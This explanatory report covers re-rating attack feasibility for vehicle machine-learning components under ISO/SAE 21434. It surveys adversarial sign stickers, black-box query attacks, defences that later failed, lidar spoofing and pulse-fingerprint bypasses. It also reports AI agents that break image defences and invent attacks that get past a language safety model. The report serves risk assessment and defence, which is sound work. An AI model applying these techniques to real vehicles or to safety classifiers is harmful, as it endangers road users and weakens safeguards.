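# Re-rating attack feasibility for machine learning components in vehicles as attacks improve

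## What does an attack feasibility rating measure, and why can it go out of date?

An attack feasibility rating is a vehicle manufacturer's judgement of how easily someone could carry out a particular attack on a vehicle. The rating can be high, medium, low or very low. Engineers assign it during development, based on what attackers can do at that time, and use it as one input to the risk assessment that guides the vehicle's security design.

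An attack feasibility rating records how much work an attacker has to do. For example, a car may have a camera behind the windscreen and a machine learning model, trained on labelled photographs, that reads speed-limit signs for the car's speed control. An attacker puts a sticker with a printed pattern on a 30 sign, and the model outputs 80, although a person walking past still sees a 30 with some graffiti on it. The work needed for this attack can decrease even if the car itself doesn't change, because researchers keep publishing better and easier ways to make such stickers.

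### From a sticker to a risk value

The rating is one step in threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a procedure in the international standard *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which the industry calls ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers start with the assets, the things in the vehicle that have value or contribute to it. In the sign case, the asset is the speed limit that the model outputs, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that nobody should be able to falsify it. They then write down a damage scenario, an adverse consequence for road users, such as the car speeding up to 80 in a street where children cross. The threat scenario is the possible cause, here somebody altering a sign so that the model misreads it. An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that would carry out the threat, here studying the model, computing a pattern, printing it, sticking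 it on the sign, and waiting for a car of the right make.

Engineers then rate the impact of the damage scenario and the feasibility of the attack path. They rate impact from negligible to severe in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), as Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). A likely fatal collision would make the sticker's safety impact severe. Engineers combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, often with a matrix. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 5 if feasibility is high and 3 if it is low, the values that ud din and Ahmed use in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026). If feasibility is very low, the value is 2, as Breier and Hou note in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026). An increase in feasibility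 can therefore raise the risk value from 2 to 5 even if the consequences of misreading the sign stay the same for the car's whole life. The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

Several attack paths can lead to the same threat. Instead of using a sticker, the attacker might project an image onto the sign or inject false images into the cable behind the camera. For such cases, the standard gives an example rule that assigns the threat the highest feasibility rating of any of its paths. Under this rule, one path becoming easy is enough to raise the threat's rating, even if the others remain hard.

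### Effort instead of probability

ISO/SAE define attack feasibility as "the ease of successfully carrying out the corresponding set of actions". TTVMA's *Industrial guideline for road vehicles cybersecurity engineering* (2026), a handbook from Taiwan's association of vehicle manufacturers, defines the four levels by effort. An attack path rates high if an attacker can complete it with low effort, medium with medium effort, low with high effort and very low with very high effort. The rating does not account for how many people might want to try.

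Most of the later discussion depends on a method from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard that laboratories use to evaluate the security of IT products. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms that the standard's 2022 edition has the same technical content as *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The manual explains why probability is a poor measure. The natural way to estimate whether an attack will happen is to consider how motivated the attackers are, but motivation is difficult to turn into a probability unless it is extremely strong or entirely absent. Effort is easier to examine because a laboratory can try to make the sticker and count the days, people and tools involved, whereas there is no comparable test of how many people in a given town will want to misdirect passing cars.

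A high feasibility rating therefore doesn't predict that an attack will happen. Attacks that require little effort may never be attempted, and a patient, well-funded group may attempt one that rates very low. Writers in the field sometimes don't keep feasibility and likelihood separate. For example, Abouelnaga and Jakobs define feasibility by effort but call it the "likelihood" of the attack path when they compute risk.

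The chance of detection also has little influence on the result. Ud din and Ahmed compared two attacks on a simulated lane-keeping system, one that sent random values and one that imitated normal signals. Some monitoring systems flagged almost every sample of the random-value attack, but none flagged more than 2.4% of the samples from the imitation attack. Both attacks received a risk value of 5.

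### Five factors and a sum

ISO/SAE 21434 lets manufacturers choose how they rate feasibility, and its Annex G gives three example methods. The attack-potential method is the most detailed. A second method uses the exploitability metrics of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scheme for scoring software flaws. The third uses only the attack vector, so an attack over a network rates high and one that needs physical access rates very low.

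Under the attack-potential method engineers give an attack path points for five kinds of effort and add them up. More points mean a harder attack and so a lower feasibility. These are the example values in Annex G, as Breier and Hou reproduce them:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; more than 6 months 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
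| Knowledge of the item or component | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A sum of 0 to 13 falls in the high feasibility band, 14 to 19 in medium, 20 to 24 in low, and 25 or more in very low. TTVMA gives the same bands and points, though its table of elapsed times stops at six months. The terminology differs in Common Criteria, where an attack worth 20 to 24 points requires "high" attack potential, which corresponds to low feasibility in a vehicle assessment.

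Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing a way to exploit it, and carrying out the attack. For the sticker, that includes the weeks spent working out a pattern that still fools the model from different distances and in different light, as well as the minute on the ladder putting it up.

Expertise means general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. The top level applies only when different steps require experts in different fields. Knowledge of the item, by contrast, is specific to this product. Public knowledge is whatever an attacker can find on the internet. Companies share restricted knowledge under non-disclosure agreements, while confidential knowledge stays within designated teams (TTVMA gives source code as an example). Only a few individuals hold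 strictly confidential knowledge.

Window of opportunity describes the access an attacker needs and how long it lasts. It is unlimited for a remote attack with no preconditions, and for owners working on their own cars. Getting into an unlocked car to use its diagnostic port counts as moderate. Equipment ranges from a laptop and simple scripts, to tools an attacker can buy without much trouble, to tools that are custom-built or very expensive, such as an electron microscope.

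TTVMA rates an attack in which someone breaks into a car's navigation unit over the mobile network and floods the internal network with messages, so that the headlights no longer respond to oncoming traffic. The attack scores 1 for time, 8 for expertise, 7 for knowledge, 0 for window of opportunity and 4 for equipment. The total of 20 makes its feasibility low, but a total of 19 would make it medium.

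The method is less precise than its scores suggest. The manual behind it states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them to the technology. The rating also depends heavily on the scale used for elapsed time. An attack that takes five weeks scores 17 in Annex G because it takes more than a month. The Common Criteria table, which rises month by month, gives the same attack 7. If the other factors add up to 10, the Annex G total is 27, which makes the attack path's feasibility very low. With the Common Criteria value, the total is 17, which would fall in the 14-to-19 band. EVITA, an older risk model for vehicle networks that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, assigns 10 points to any attack that takes between one and six months.

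Breier and Hou cite other objections to the method. Greiner and colleagues report from within the industry that it gives inconsistent results and that analysts understand window of opportunity in very different ways. Schröder and Breier, in work on machine learning models in automated driving, concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort. That last objection applies directly to the sign reader and is a reason to keep the five separate scores on file along with the total.

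### How a sticker fools a model

The sticker creates an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Attackers can make the change digitally, in the pixels of an image, or physically, in the scene the camera sees. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, describes physical versions that used stickers, printed images, projected light and 3D-printed objects.

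How an attacker alters the picture depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's internal structure and learned parameters, and can calculate which changes to the picture will push the output towards 80. With black-box access, the attacker can at most feed in pictures and observe the output, and may have no contact with the model before the attack. Grey-box access lies between the two.

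Adversarial examples can also transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another that does the same job. An attacker can download a free traffic-sign recognition model, use white-box methods to design a sticker that fools it, and put that sticker in front of a car whose model is secret. Transfer is never certain for a particular pair of models, but where it works, keeping the manufacturer's model secret protects the car much less than the points assigned for secrecy suggest.

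Kühr and colleagues used these degrees of access as the knowledge factor when they rated published camera attacks under the vehicle standard. They put a sticker attack in the low-risk group, despite its potential for serious harm, because it required white-box knowledge and specialised equipment. Every physical-world attack in their high-risk group was black-box. Their other criteria were expertise and the distance from which the attack works, which they treated as the window of opportunity. They did not include elapsed time, the factor that changes most when somebody publishes a method.

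### What the date changes

Annex G ties the rating to a date. According to Breier and Hou, engineers rate elapsed time against "the state of expert knowledge at the time of rating", and the expertise an attack requires also depends on that state. The parent method's definition of elapsed time has no such clause and requires a worst-case estimate. But the Common Criteria's discussion of equipment does cover this effect, noting that other people may create attack tools that need little expertise and distribute them freely over the internet.

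Breier and Hou score attacks separately for the first attacker and for those who follow. In one attack, someone fires an electromagnetic pulse at a chip while it checks whether new software is genuine, which makes the check fail. The first person to manage this on a given chip needs up to six months, expert skill and specialised equipment, which makes 27 points, or very low feasibility. A follower who has the published procedure needs the same skill and equipment but only about a week to attack the same chip, which makes 11 points, or high feasibility. Breier and Hou derived these levels from published attacks and did not time anyone, so the exact totals are open to argument. Publication matters most where the difficulty lay in discovering the method. It makes little difference to reading data out through a debugging port that the manufacturer left open, which scores 4 for the first attacker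 and 3 for the follower.

That is true of the sign reader, where the first sticker may take an expert months of experiments to develop. Once a paper and its code are public, a later attacker can skip most of that time and needs less skill. TTVMA gives a layman zero points, and its example of a layman is an ordinary person who follows published attack steps.

Required knowledge can fall in the same way, when someone finds a method that doesn't need secret information. A measured example from ud din and Ahmed concerns lane keeping rather than a camera model. In their simulation, the attacker falsifies the car's reported position in its lane, and the car steers itself out of the lane. In one version of the attack, the attacker uses confidential design data about the vehicle and its control software. In the other, the attacker learns everything needed from recordings of ordinary traffic on the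 car's internal network. Both versions pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course, and 0.9 metres is enough to leave the lane. The first version scores 21 points and the second 8, which raises feasibility from low to high. Of the 13-point difference, seven points come from knowledge of the item and three each from time and expertise. The researchers assigned the scores themselves, but the second would have to rise by six points to leave the high band.

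The equipment score can change over time partly because software counts as equipment. Extensive attack scripts that someone has to develop count as specialised equipment and score 4 points, while simple scripts that anyone can download count as standard and score 0. A sticker attack needs little hardware beyond a printer, so its equipment score depends mostly on whether good software for designing the pattern is available. Hardware prices matter more for other attacks. Breier and Hou put the cost of equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage at tens of US dollars, and for electromagnetic pulses at a few hundred.

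Window of opportunity, by contrast, stays at 4 points in both versions of ud din and Ahmed's comparison, because each attacker has to reach the same internal network. It depends mostly on the vehicle and its surroundings: which connections the car has, who can get near it, and, for the sign reader, the fact that road signs stand unguarded beside public roads. A new attack method can still change the score somewhat, for instance by working from further away or needing fewer trials on the real car. Breier and Hou also show that the score depends heavily on who the attacker is, with 0 points for an owner and 10 for a stranger who would have to remove a control unit and put it back unnoticed.

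Four of the five factors can fall without any change to the car. They seldom rise again by themselves, because nobody can withdraw a method that others have already copied. To raise the score, the manufacturer has to act, for example by retraining the model or adding a check against map data. A rating based on the attack vector alone would not reflect these changes, because the sticker reaches the camera by the same route however long it took to design.

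ISO/SAE's stated aim is to keep vehicle engineering up to date with "evolving attack methods", and Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues argue in *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) that organisations must repeat risk analysis because attackers' capabilities keep developing. The high, medium and low feasibility bands are 14, 6 and 5 points wide. In Breier and Hou's examples, the state of published knowledge alone changes an attack's score by as much as 16 points, enough to move it from very low to high.

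## How fast have attacks on machine learning models improved?

Attacks on image models have improved slowly against the few defended models that outsiders tested hard from the beginning, with years of new attacks lowering accuracy by only one to three percentage points. Many other defended models lost tens of points at once in their first thorough outside test.

Both findings come from experiments that kept the target model the same, because a higher success rate against a newer model might only mean that the newer model was weaker. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a fixed limit. This limit is normally a maximum change per pixel, small enough that people still recognise the picture. The lower the robust accuracy, the stronger the attack. Most researchers measured it on two old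 collections of small pictures. MNIST holds handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and dogs. Most of the measurements date from 2017 to 2021, so they are better evidence of how fast attacks improved in those years than of what attackers can do now.

### Two models that stayed the same

The cleanest record comes from Aleksander Madry's laboratory at MIT. In 2017 it trained one model on each collection, invited anyone to attack them, and posted the results on two web pages, *MNIST challenge* (2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017). The laboratory had hardened both models by adversarial training, generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly. At first it kept the learned parameters secret, so entrants had only black-box access. It released the parameters in October and December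 2017, and then ranked white-box attacks on the same two models.

| Date of attack | Accuracy left, MNIST model | Accuracy left, CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| August to October 2019 | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| August 2021 | 88.00% | – |

Without any attack, the MNIST model classifies 98.53% of its test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 model 87.14%. New attacks lowered the MNIST model's accuracy by 1.62 percentage points over almost four years. The laboratory stopped accepting entries in May 2022. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell by 3.01 points in under two years, and more than two thirds of that drop came in the first eight months.

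Part of even this small decline came from more computing and more careful tuning. On the day the white-box ranking for MNIST opened, one run of a standard attack left 92.52% accuracy, and the same attack with 50 random restarts left 89.62%. Repeating an existing attack thus removed 2.9 points, nearly twice as much as all the later research. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method behind the 2019 figures in the table, found that the standard attack would also have taken first place on MNIST with good tuning. It left 88.21% accuracy, slightly less than the new method did.

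The contests also give a rough idea of how much secrecy protected the models. The best entry reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 63.39% while its parameters were secret, and a standard attack reduced it to 47.04% once they were public. For MNIST, the figures were 92.76% and 89.62%. Entrants in the secret phase could hardly experiment on the real model, because they had to email a finished set of images and wait for the predictions. They relied on transfer, which means creating images that fool their own models and hoping those images also fool the real one. This is a weak method. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time.

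An attacker who can query the model freely does much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a newer black-box attack, Square Attack, on the same CIFAR-10 model with up to 5,000 queries per image. It reduced the model's accuracy to 53.10%, which closes about half of the gap between the best secret-phase entry and the strongest white-box attacks. On the MNIST model, it reduced accuracy to 88.56% and beat every white-box attack they tested, so keeping that model's parameters secret gave no measurable protection against an attacker who could make enough queries.

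### Fewer queries for the same result

A black-box attacker's work depends largely on the number of queries, because each one takes time and querying a real control unit requires access to it. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) argues that the number of queries directly determines how serious a threat a black-box attack is. It addresses the harder case, in which the attacker sees only the model's final answer. In the easier case, the attacker also sees the scores behind the answer, such as 0.7 for "30" and 0.2 for "80".

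Two early score-based attacks, ZOO from 2017 and NES from 2018, used many queries to estimate which way to change an image. Later attacks needed fewer, but query totals from separate papers can't be combined into one trend because they depend on image size, the permitted change, the model and when the researchers gave up on an image. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, but they give ratios between attacks rather than a yearly rate of improvement.

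*Square Attack* (2019) compares score-based attacks on three models using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of more detailed pictures. SignHunter, the closest rival in average queries, needed 1.8 to 3 times as many as Square Attack. Another rival's median number of queries was close to Square Attack's, but its average was 2 to 7 times higher and it failed much more often. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) also reports that Square Attack used fewer queries on average and failed less often than three competitors. In the same study, an attempt to speed up the attack by altering more of the image at each step raised the number of queries and hardly improved the success rate.

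Among attacks that use only the model's final answer, HopSkipJump improved on the earlier Boundary Attack. *Back in Black* (2021) describes tests on defended MNIST models in which HopSkipJump outperformed Boundary Attack and a third method with the same number of queries. HopSkipJump can also send most of its queries in batches, which makes the attack take less time.

Cutting the number of queries an attack needs by two thirds can leave its feasibility score unchanged or lower it by 13 points, depending on how long each query takes. Suppose an improved attack needs 5,000 queries instead of 15,000. If the attacker has the control unit on a bench and gets one answer per second, the time needed falls from about four hours to under an hour and a half. Both times count as "up to 1 day" in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 and score 0. If each query takes four minutes, because somebody has to put a printed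 sign in front of a real camera, the time falls from about six weeks to two. The elapsed time score then drops from 17 to 4, which is enough to move an attack path from very low feasibility to high. These numbers are only illustrative, but because the effect depends on query time, a manufacturer needs to know how quickly an attacker can query its particular component before it can judge a new black-box attack.

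### Defences that failed

The two MIT models resisted attack unusually well. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in the wider field, in which researchers propose defences and others break them, starting with Carlini and Wagner's early work evading ten detection methods. Three later studies tested enough defences to show how often they were broken.

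*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defence would withstand a white-box attacker, meaning one with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the defences depended on obfuscated gradients. A gradient shows which small changes to a picture would most increase the model's error, and white-box attackers normally use it to choose their changes. The seven defences made the gradient useless or misleading, by accident or by design, but left the model's errors in place. Standard attacks failed to find these errors, so the developers mistakenly concluded that their defences had made the models robust.

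Athalye and his co-authors circumvented six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Four of the seven had 0% accuracy left, and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%. The remaining two defences did not hide their gradients and used forms of adversarial training. The method from Madry's laboratory kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% under a tighter limit on pixel changes.

Developers responded by testing their defences more seriously, using adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way by their developers rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and circumvented all of them. The developers of all but one acknowledged that the attack worked. One defence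 was so unstable that it misclassified an unaltered picture 5 to 10% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues used only techniques that other researchers had published, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They concluded that the problem was how people tested defences, and that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

A month later, Croce and Hein showed that an automatic test could still reveal many overstated results. Their free software package, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and has no settings to adjust. They ran it on models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 models without random components, and the difference for the remaining model was 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. AutoAttack also lowered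 all nine results for defences that use randomness, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The table compares some of the published figures with what a stronger attack left. The first row is one of the two MIT models.

| Defence | Developers' figure | After a stronger attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% accuracy | 44.04% | Croce and Hein |
| Adversarial interpolation training, CIFAR-10 | 68.7% accuracy | 36.45% | Croce and Hein |
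| A defence by Taghanaki and others, MNIST | 64.25% accuracy | 0.00% | Croce and Hein |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| A statistical detector of adversarial examples, CIFAR-10 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The second defence was almost 8 points behind the first, but in 2019 it seemed to be more than 20 points ahead, so anyone choosing between them would have preferred it. Croce and Hein found several defences like this, whose developers believed they had beaten the 2018 model when they had fallen short of it.

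### Where the benchmark stands now

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, grew out of this work. It tests every model with AutoAttack and lists a lower figure if someone has found a better attack. Its CIFAR-10 table has 99 entries, the newest from 2024. The top model is 93.68% accurate without an attack and 73.71% accurate under attack, so attacks can still make it misclassify about a fifth of the pictures. An undefended model has 0.0% accuracy under attack. The model from Madry's laboratory ranks 79th with 44.04%, the same figure that AutoAttack gave in 2020.

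On this benchmark, defenders have gained much more than attackers. The best robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in about six years, while new attacks lowered the older model's robust accuracy by 3 points. Much of the gain came from larger models and from training on up to 300 million synthetic images. A vehicle already on the road benefits only if its manufacturer replaces the model, and its control unit may lack the computing power for a larger one.

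The ranking also shows that AutoAttack, an automatic test, sometimes overestimates a model's robustness. For most of the leading models, accuracy under AutoAttack is within a few hundredths of a percentage point of accuracy under the best known attack. But the accuracy of one design from 2021 fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with examples made on a related model. The accuracy of a version of k-winners-take-all fell from 18.50% to 7.40% with a few more repetitions of two attacks already in AutoAttack.

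The situation in 2026 is similar. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* treats adversarial training as the defence that still holds up in tests, but lists serious drawbacks. It becomes harder to apply as models grow, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and gives little protection against kinds of alteration the model wasn't trained on. Other defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only changes too small for a person to notice, and it takes a lot of extra computing.

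### What slow erosion and sudden collapse mean for a rating

Neither pattern translates directly into feasibility points, because robust accuracy measures the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack, while feasibility measures the effort an attack takes. The attacks of 2017 already succeeded on some of the MNIST pictures that the model otherwise read correctly. An attacker who can choose the target will choose one of those, and so gains nothing when the share of vulnerable pictures rises by another percentage point or two. The contest rankings don't record how many days an entrant worked or how much skill the attack took, both of which an engineer has to score.

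The attacker in these experiments also sets the exact value of every pixel in an image that goes straight into the model. Someone who attacks the sign reader with a sticker, by contrast, can change a small area as much as they like but cannot control the rest of the scene. A model that resists tiny changes to every pixel may still misread a sign with a sticker on it, so physical attacks on vehicle sensors need their own measurements.

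With those reservations, if outsiders have attacked a type of model for years and removed only a few points of robust accuracy, its resistance is unlikely to disappear between reviews. The effort needed to attack it can still fall quickly, because tools spread. Before 2020, a serious white-box test of a defended model needed an expert who could choose and tune several attacks. AutoAttack runs several attacks without tuning, and anyone can download it. If that lowers the expertise an attack needs from expert to proficient and the equipment from specialised to standard, the attack path's score falls by 7 points. A path that scored 20, at the bottom of the low-feasibility band, would then score 13 and rate as high feasibility, even though the model's robust accuracy had hardly changed.

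Sudden collapse differs from gradual decline because the original rating was already wrong when engineers assigned it. The tools that broke the thirteen defences in 2020 already existed, so a capable attacker could have used them earlier. Suppose engineers had relied on one of those defences and assumed that an expert would need more than a month to defeat it, which scores 17 for elapsed time. A published, working attack could reduce that to a week or less, which scores 1. The engineers would have seen no gradual decline beforehand, because the developers' own figure stays the same until someone outside runs a better test.

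Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. This imbalance makes such surprises likely. For a new rating, who has tested a defence and how therefore matters more than its reported accuracy. Engineers can reasonably base a score on a defence that several independent groups have attacked with methods designed for it. Some of the highest reported accuracy figures turned out to be the most wrong, so a high figure is weak evidence if only the defence's developers have tested it.

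Some cases fit neither pattern. In Croce and Hein's results, most of the smaller drops were a few points, but some models lost 9, 11 or 15 points. A moderate loss like this may mean that the developers tested the model fairly well but missed something, or that a better attack will cause a much larger loss later.

### AI systems that build attacks

Human experts developed all of these attacks, and the supply of experts limited how many defences anyone examined. AI systems have begun to do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could do it as agents that write, run and revise programs without help. Each agent received the code of a defended image model and 1,000 pictures, and had to alter the pictures within the usual limits. A defence counted as broken when its accuracy fell below half its original level.

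The test used 51 defences in code that researchers had released with their papers or that others had written later, which was often untidy and poorly documented. It also used 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy for students to analyse. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences, and it broke 13 of the 24 course exercises. With the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 6 of the research defences and 18 of the exercises.

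A run through all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with a single graphics processor, or an average of 19 to 45 minutes per defence. Language model costs ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

In early 2025, general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The successes came only after the researchers had built an agent specially for the task and divided the work into four steps. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a common software library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Access to the paper that described the defence did not help them, and neither did a published attack on it. The agents were well behind human experts, who had broken more than thirty published defences by then.

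The 21% may overstate or understate what agents can do. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, and the language models may have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because the agents gained little when given such an attack. They also warned that breaking one implementation of a defence does not prove that its best version is weak. But the agents ran on language models that are now old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost doubled its predecessor's result on the research code. The figure is better treated as a minimum for what agents could do at the end of 2026.

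By March 2026 agents were also inventing attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents with access to a library of earlier attacks produced new ones that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The targets were language models, not image models. Against one safety model, the best new attack succeeded on up to 80% of a set of harmful requests, compared with at most 50% for the older methods. Attacks that the agents had developed on unrelated models also worked against a model that its developers had hardened against manipulation. Six years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that designing adaptive attacks could not be automated. The new result makes their conclusion a poor basis for a long-lasting rating, although it does not show that agents can break any image defence.

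In the attack-potential method, agents of this kind mainly affect the scores for elapsed time and expertise. If an agent finishes its task in less than an hour and the rest of the attack is equally quick, elapsed time scores 0. An attacker who can leave the analysis to the agent may need only proficient skill. *AutoAdvExBench* does not show a similar effect on the score for knowledge of the component, because its agents were given the complete code and model. A manufacturer may keep both confidential, which adds 7 points.

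## How has the feasibility of attacks on vehicle perception changed?

Between 2019 and 2025, attacks on lidar, a laser sensor that many self-driving cars rely on, advanced from indoor bench tests to a car moving at 60 km/h. Newer sensors blocked the early methods, but the same researchers who measured that protection soon found ways around much of it. For altered traffic signs, some evidence suggests lower feasibility, as two researchers who tried to repeat a published attack found it harder and less reliable than its paper suggested.

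A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections to measure the distance to points on surrounding surfaces. Together the points form a point cloud, in which a trained model detects cars and pedestrians. In a spoofing attack, an attacker fires a laser at the sensor so that it records false distances. The attacker may inject an object that isn't there, which can make the car brake hard, or remove a real one, which can make the car drive into it.

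### Fake vehicles made from a few points

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) attacked Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, through a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar. Earlier equipment could inject about ten false points. With a faster laser driver and a lens, they injected around 100, of which 60 were reliable. This was still too few to imitate a car. They also tried 100 angles and 100 random shapes without regard to the model, and Apollo reported no obstacle for any of them.

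They then used white-box access to the model to calculate which arrangements of points it would detect as an obstacle about 5 metres ahead. Ordinary optimisation succeeded about 30% of the time, and combining it with a search over many starting positions raised this to about 75%. The test was still far from real road conditions, because they fired the laser indoors and added the resulting points to recordings of drives in California.

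A year later, an attacker no longer needed the model. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, first showed that the earlier attack was narrow, since 20 patterns of points that fooled a later version of Apollo all failed against two other detectors. They then found a weakness that all three detectors shared. A real car just ahead reflects about 2,000 points, but a partly hidden car reflects far fewer, and the detectors classified such sparse patterns as cars even when nothing stood in the way. By copying these patterns, they fooled all three detectors about 80% of the time, again on recorded data. If a manufacturer keeps its model confidential, this kind of result can cut the score for required knowledge from 7 to 0.

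The same paper also gave a reason to lower the feasibility rating. One of its defences, which checks whether anything in the scene could explain the missing points, reduced the attack's success rate to 5.5%. But this defence depends on the attacker being able to inject only a few points, and attackers soon overcame that limit.

### What newer sensors blocked

The early attacks all used the VLP-16 lidar, which went on sale in 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars, six of them newer designs. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, enough to form the shape of a complete car. An attacker with this equipment no longer has to exploit a weakness in the model, and so needs less knowledge of machine learning. The researchers warned that defences like the one from 2020 might no longer work.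 They also released their hardware designs and parts list, which saves later attackers time.

On the newer sensors, however, the attacker could no longer place a chosen shape. Doing so requires firing at exactly the right moment, and most newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses. The Hesai XT32 instead appears to send pulses in pairs and vary the gap between them so that it can recognise its own reflections, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, but the features also hinder attackers.

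Sato and colleagues estimated the effect by applying the measured timing errors to a simulated fake car. Without random timing, the fake car fooled five detector designs 80 to 100% of the time. With random timing, the average fell to between 16 and 34%. These detectors had all been trained on the same road dataset, and the choice of dataset mattered a great deal. One design was still fooled 100% of the time when its developers had trained it on a different public dataset, but only 10% of the time in the version used in Apollo. A manufacturer that lowers its feasibility rating because it has bought a newer lidar therefore also needs to test its own trained model.

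The best existing method for removing objects also stopped working on the newer sensors, because it too depended on timing. But the researchers devised a high-frequency removal attack that doesn't. Its laser fires a million pulses per second, faster than the lidar fires its own, so a false pulse arrives during every measurement. Real points jump to random distances or disappear, and the object's shape is lost. The attacker doesn't need to know how the lidar scans. In a test with real vehicles, five cars in front of the sensor stayed undetected for more than ten seconds.

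Pulse fingerprinting stopped this attack. On the XT32, which uses fingerprinting, the attack removed only 2.1% of the points in the area it reached, compared with 80% on one of the sensors with random timing. At that stage, an engineer could reasonably give a car with a fingerprinting lidar a lower attack feasibility rating than a car without one.

### How the fingerprint failed

Those grounds did not last long. The conference that featured the nine-lidar study opened on 26 February 2024. On the same day, at a vehicle security workshop, Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues presented an early version of an attack designed to bypass pulse fingerprinting (*WIP*, 2024). The two teams shared several members.

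The full version, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, appeared a year later. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* explained why the attack works. The sensor has to tolerate small errors in the gap between paired pulses. If the attacker's pulses are closer together than that tolerance, some pair will always match; otherwise, the chance of a match is roughly the tolerance divided by the interval between attack pulses. The researchers put the XT32's tolerance at 42 nanoseconds. At a million pulses per second, the interval is 1,000 nanoseconds, so the chance is about 4%, not far from the 2.1% in the earlier test. At 24 million pulses per second, the interval is also about 42 nanoseconds, so almost every measurement should fail.

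A laser firing that fast overheats and loses power. The researchers solved this by firing only while the lidar scans the object they want to hide, which lets the laser rest for up to 97% of the time. They time the firing with a light detector that picks up the lidar's beam. This version removed 96% of the points on the XT32 and all of them on another fingerprinting sensor, the Hesai AT128. The original attack removed at most about 20% on either sensor.

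A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match, but it would need more laser energy. That could harm people's eyes, and it would leave less power for measuring distance. Manufacturers may therefore struggle to restore the protection by changing the pulses alone.

### From the bench to a moving car

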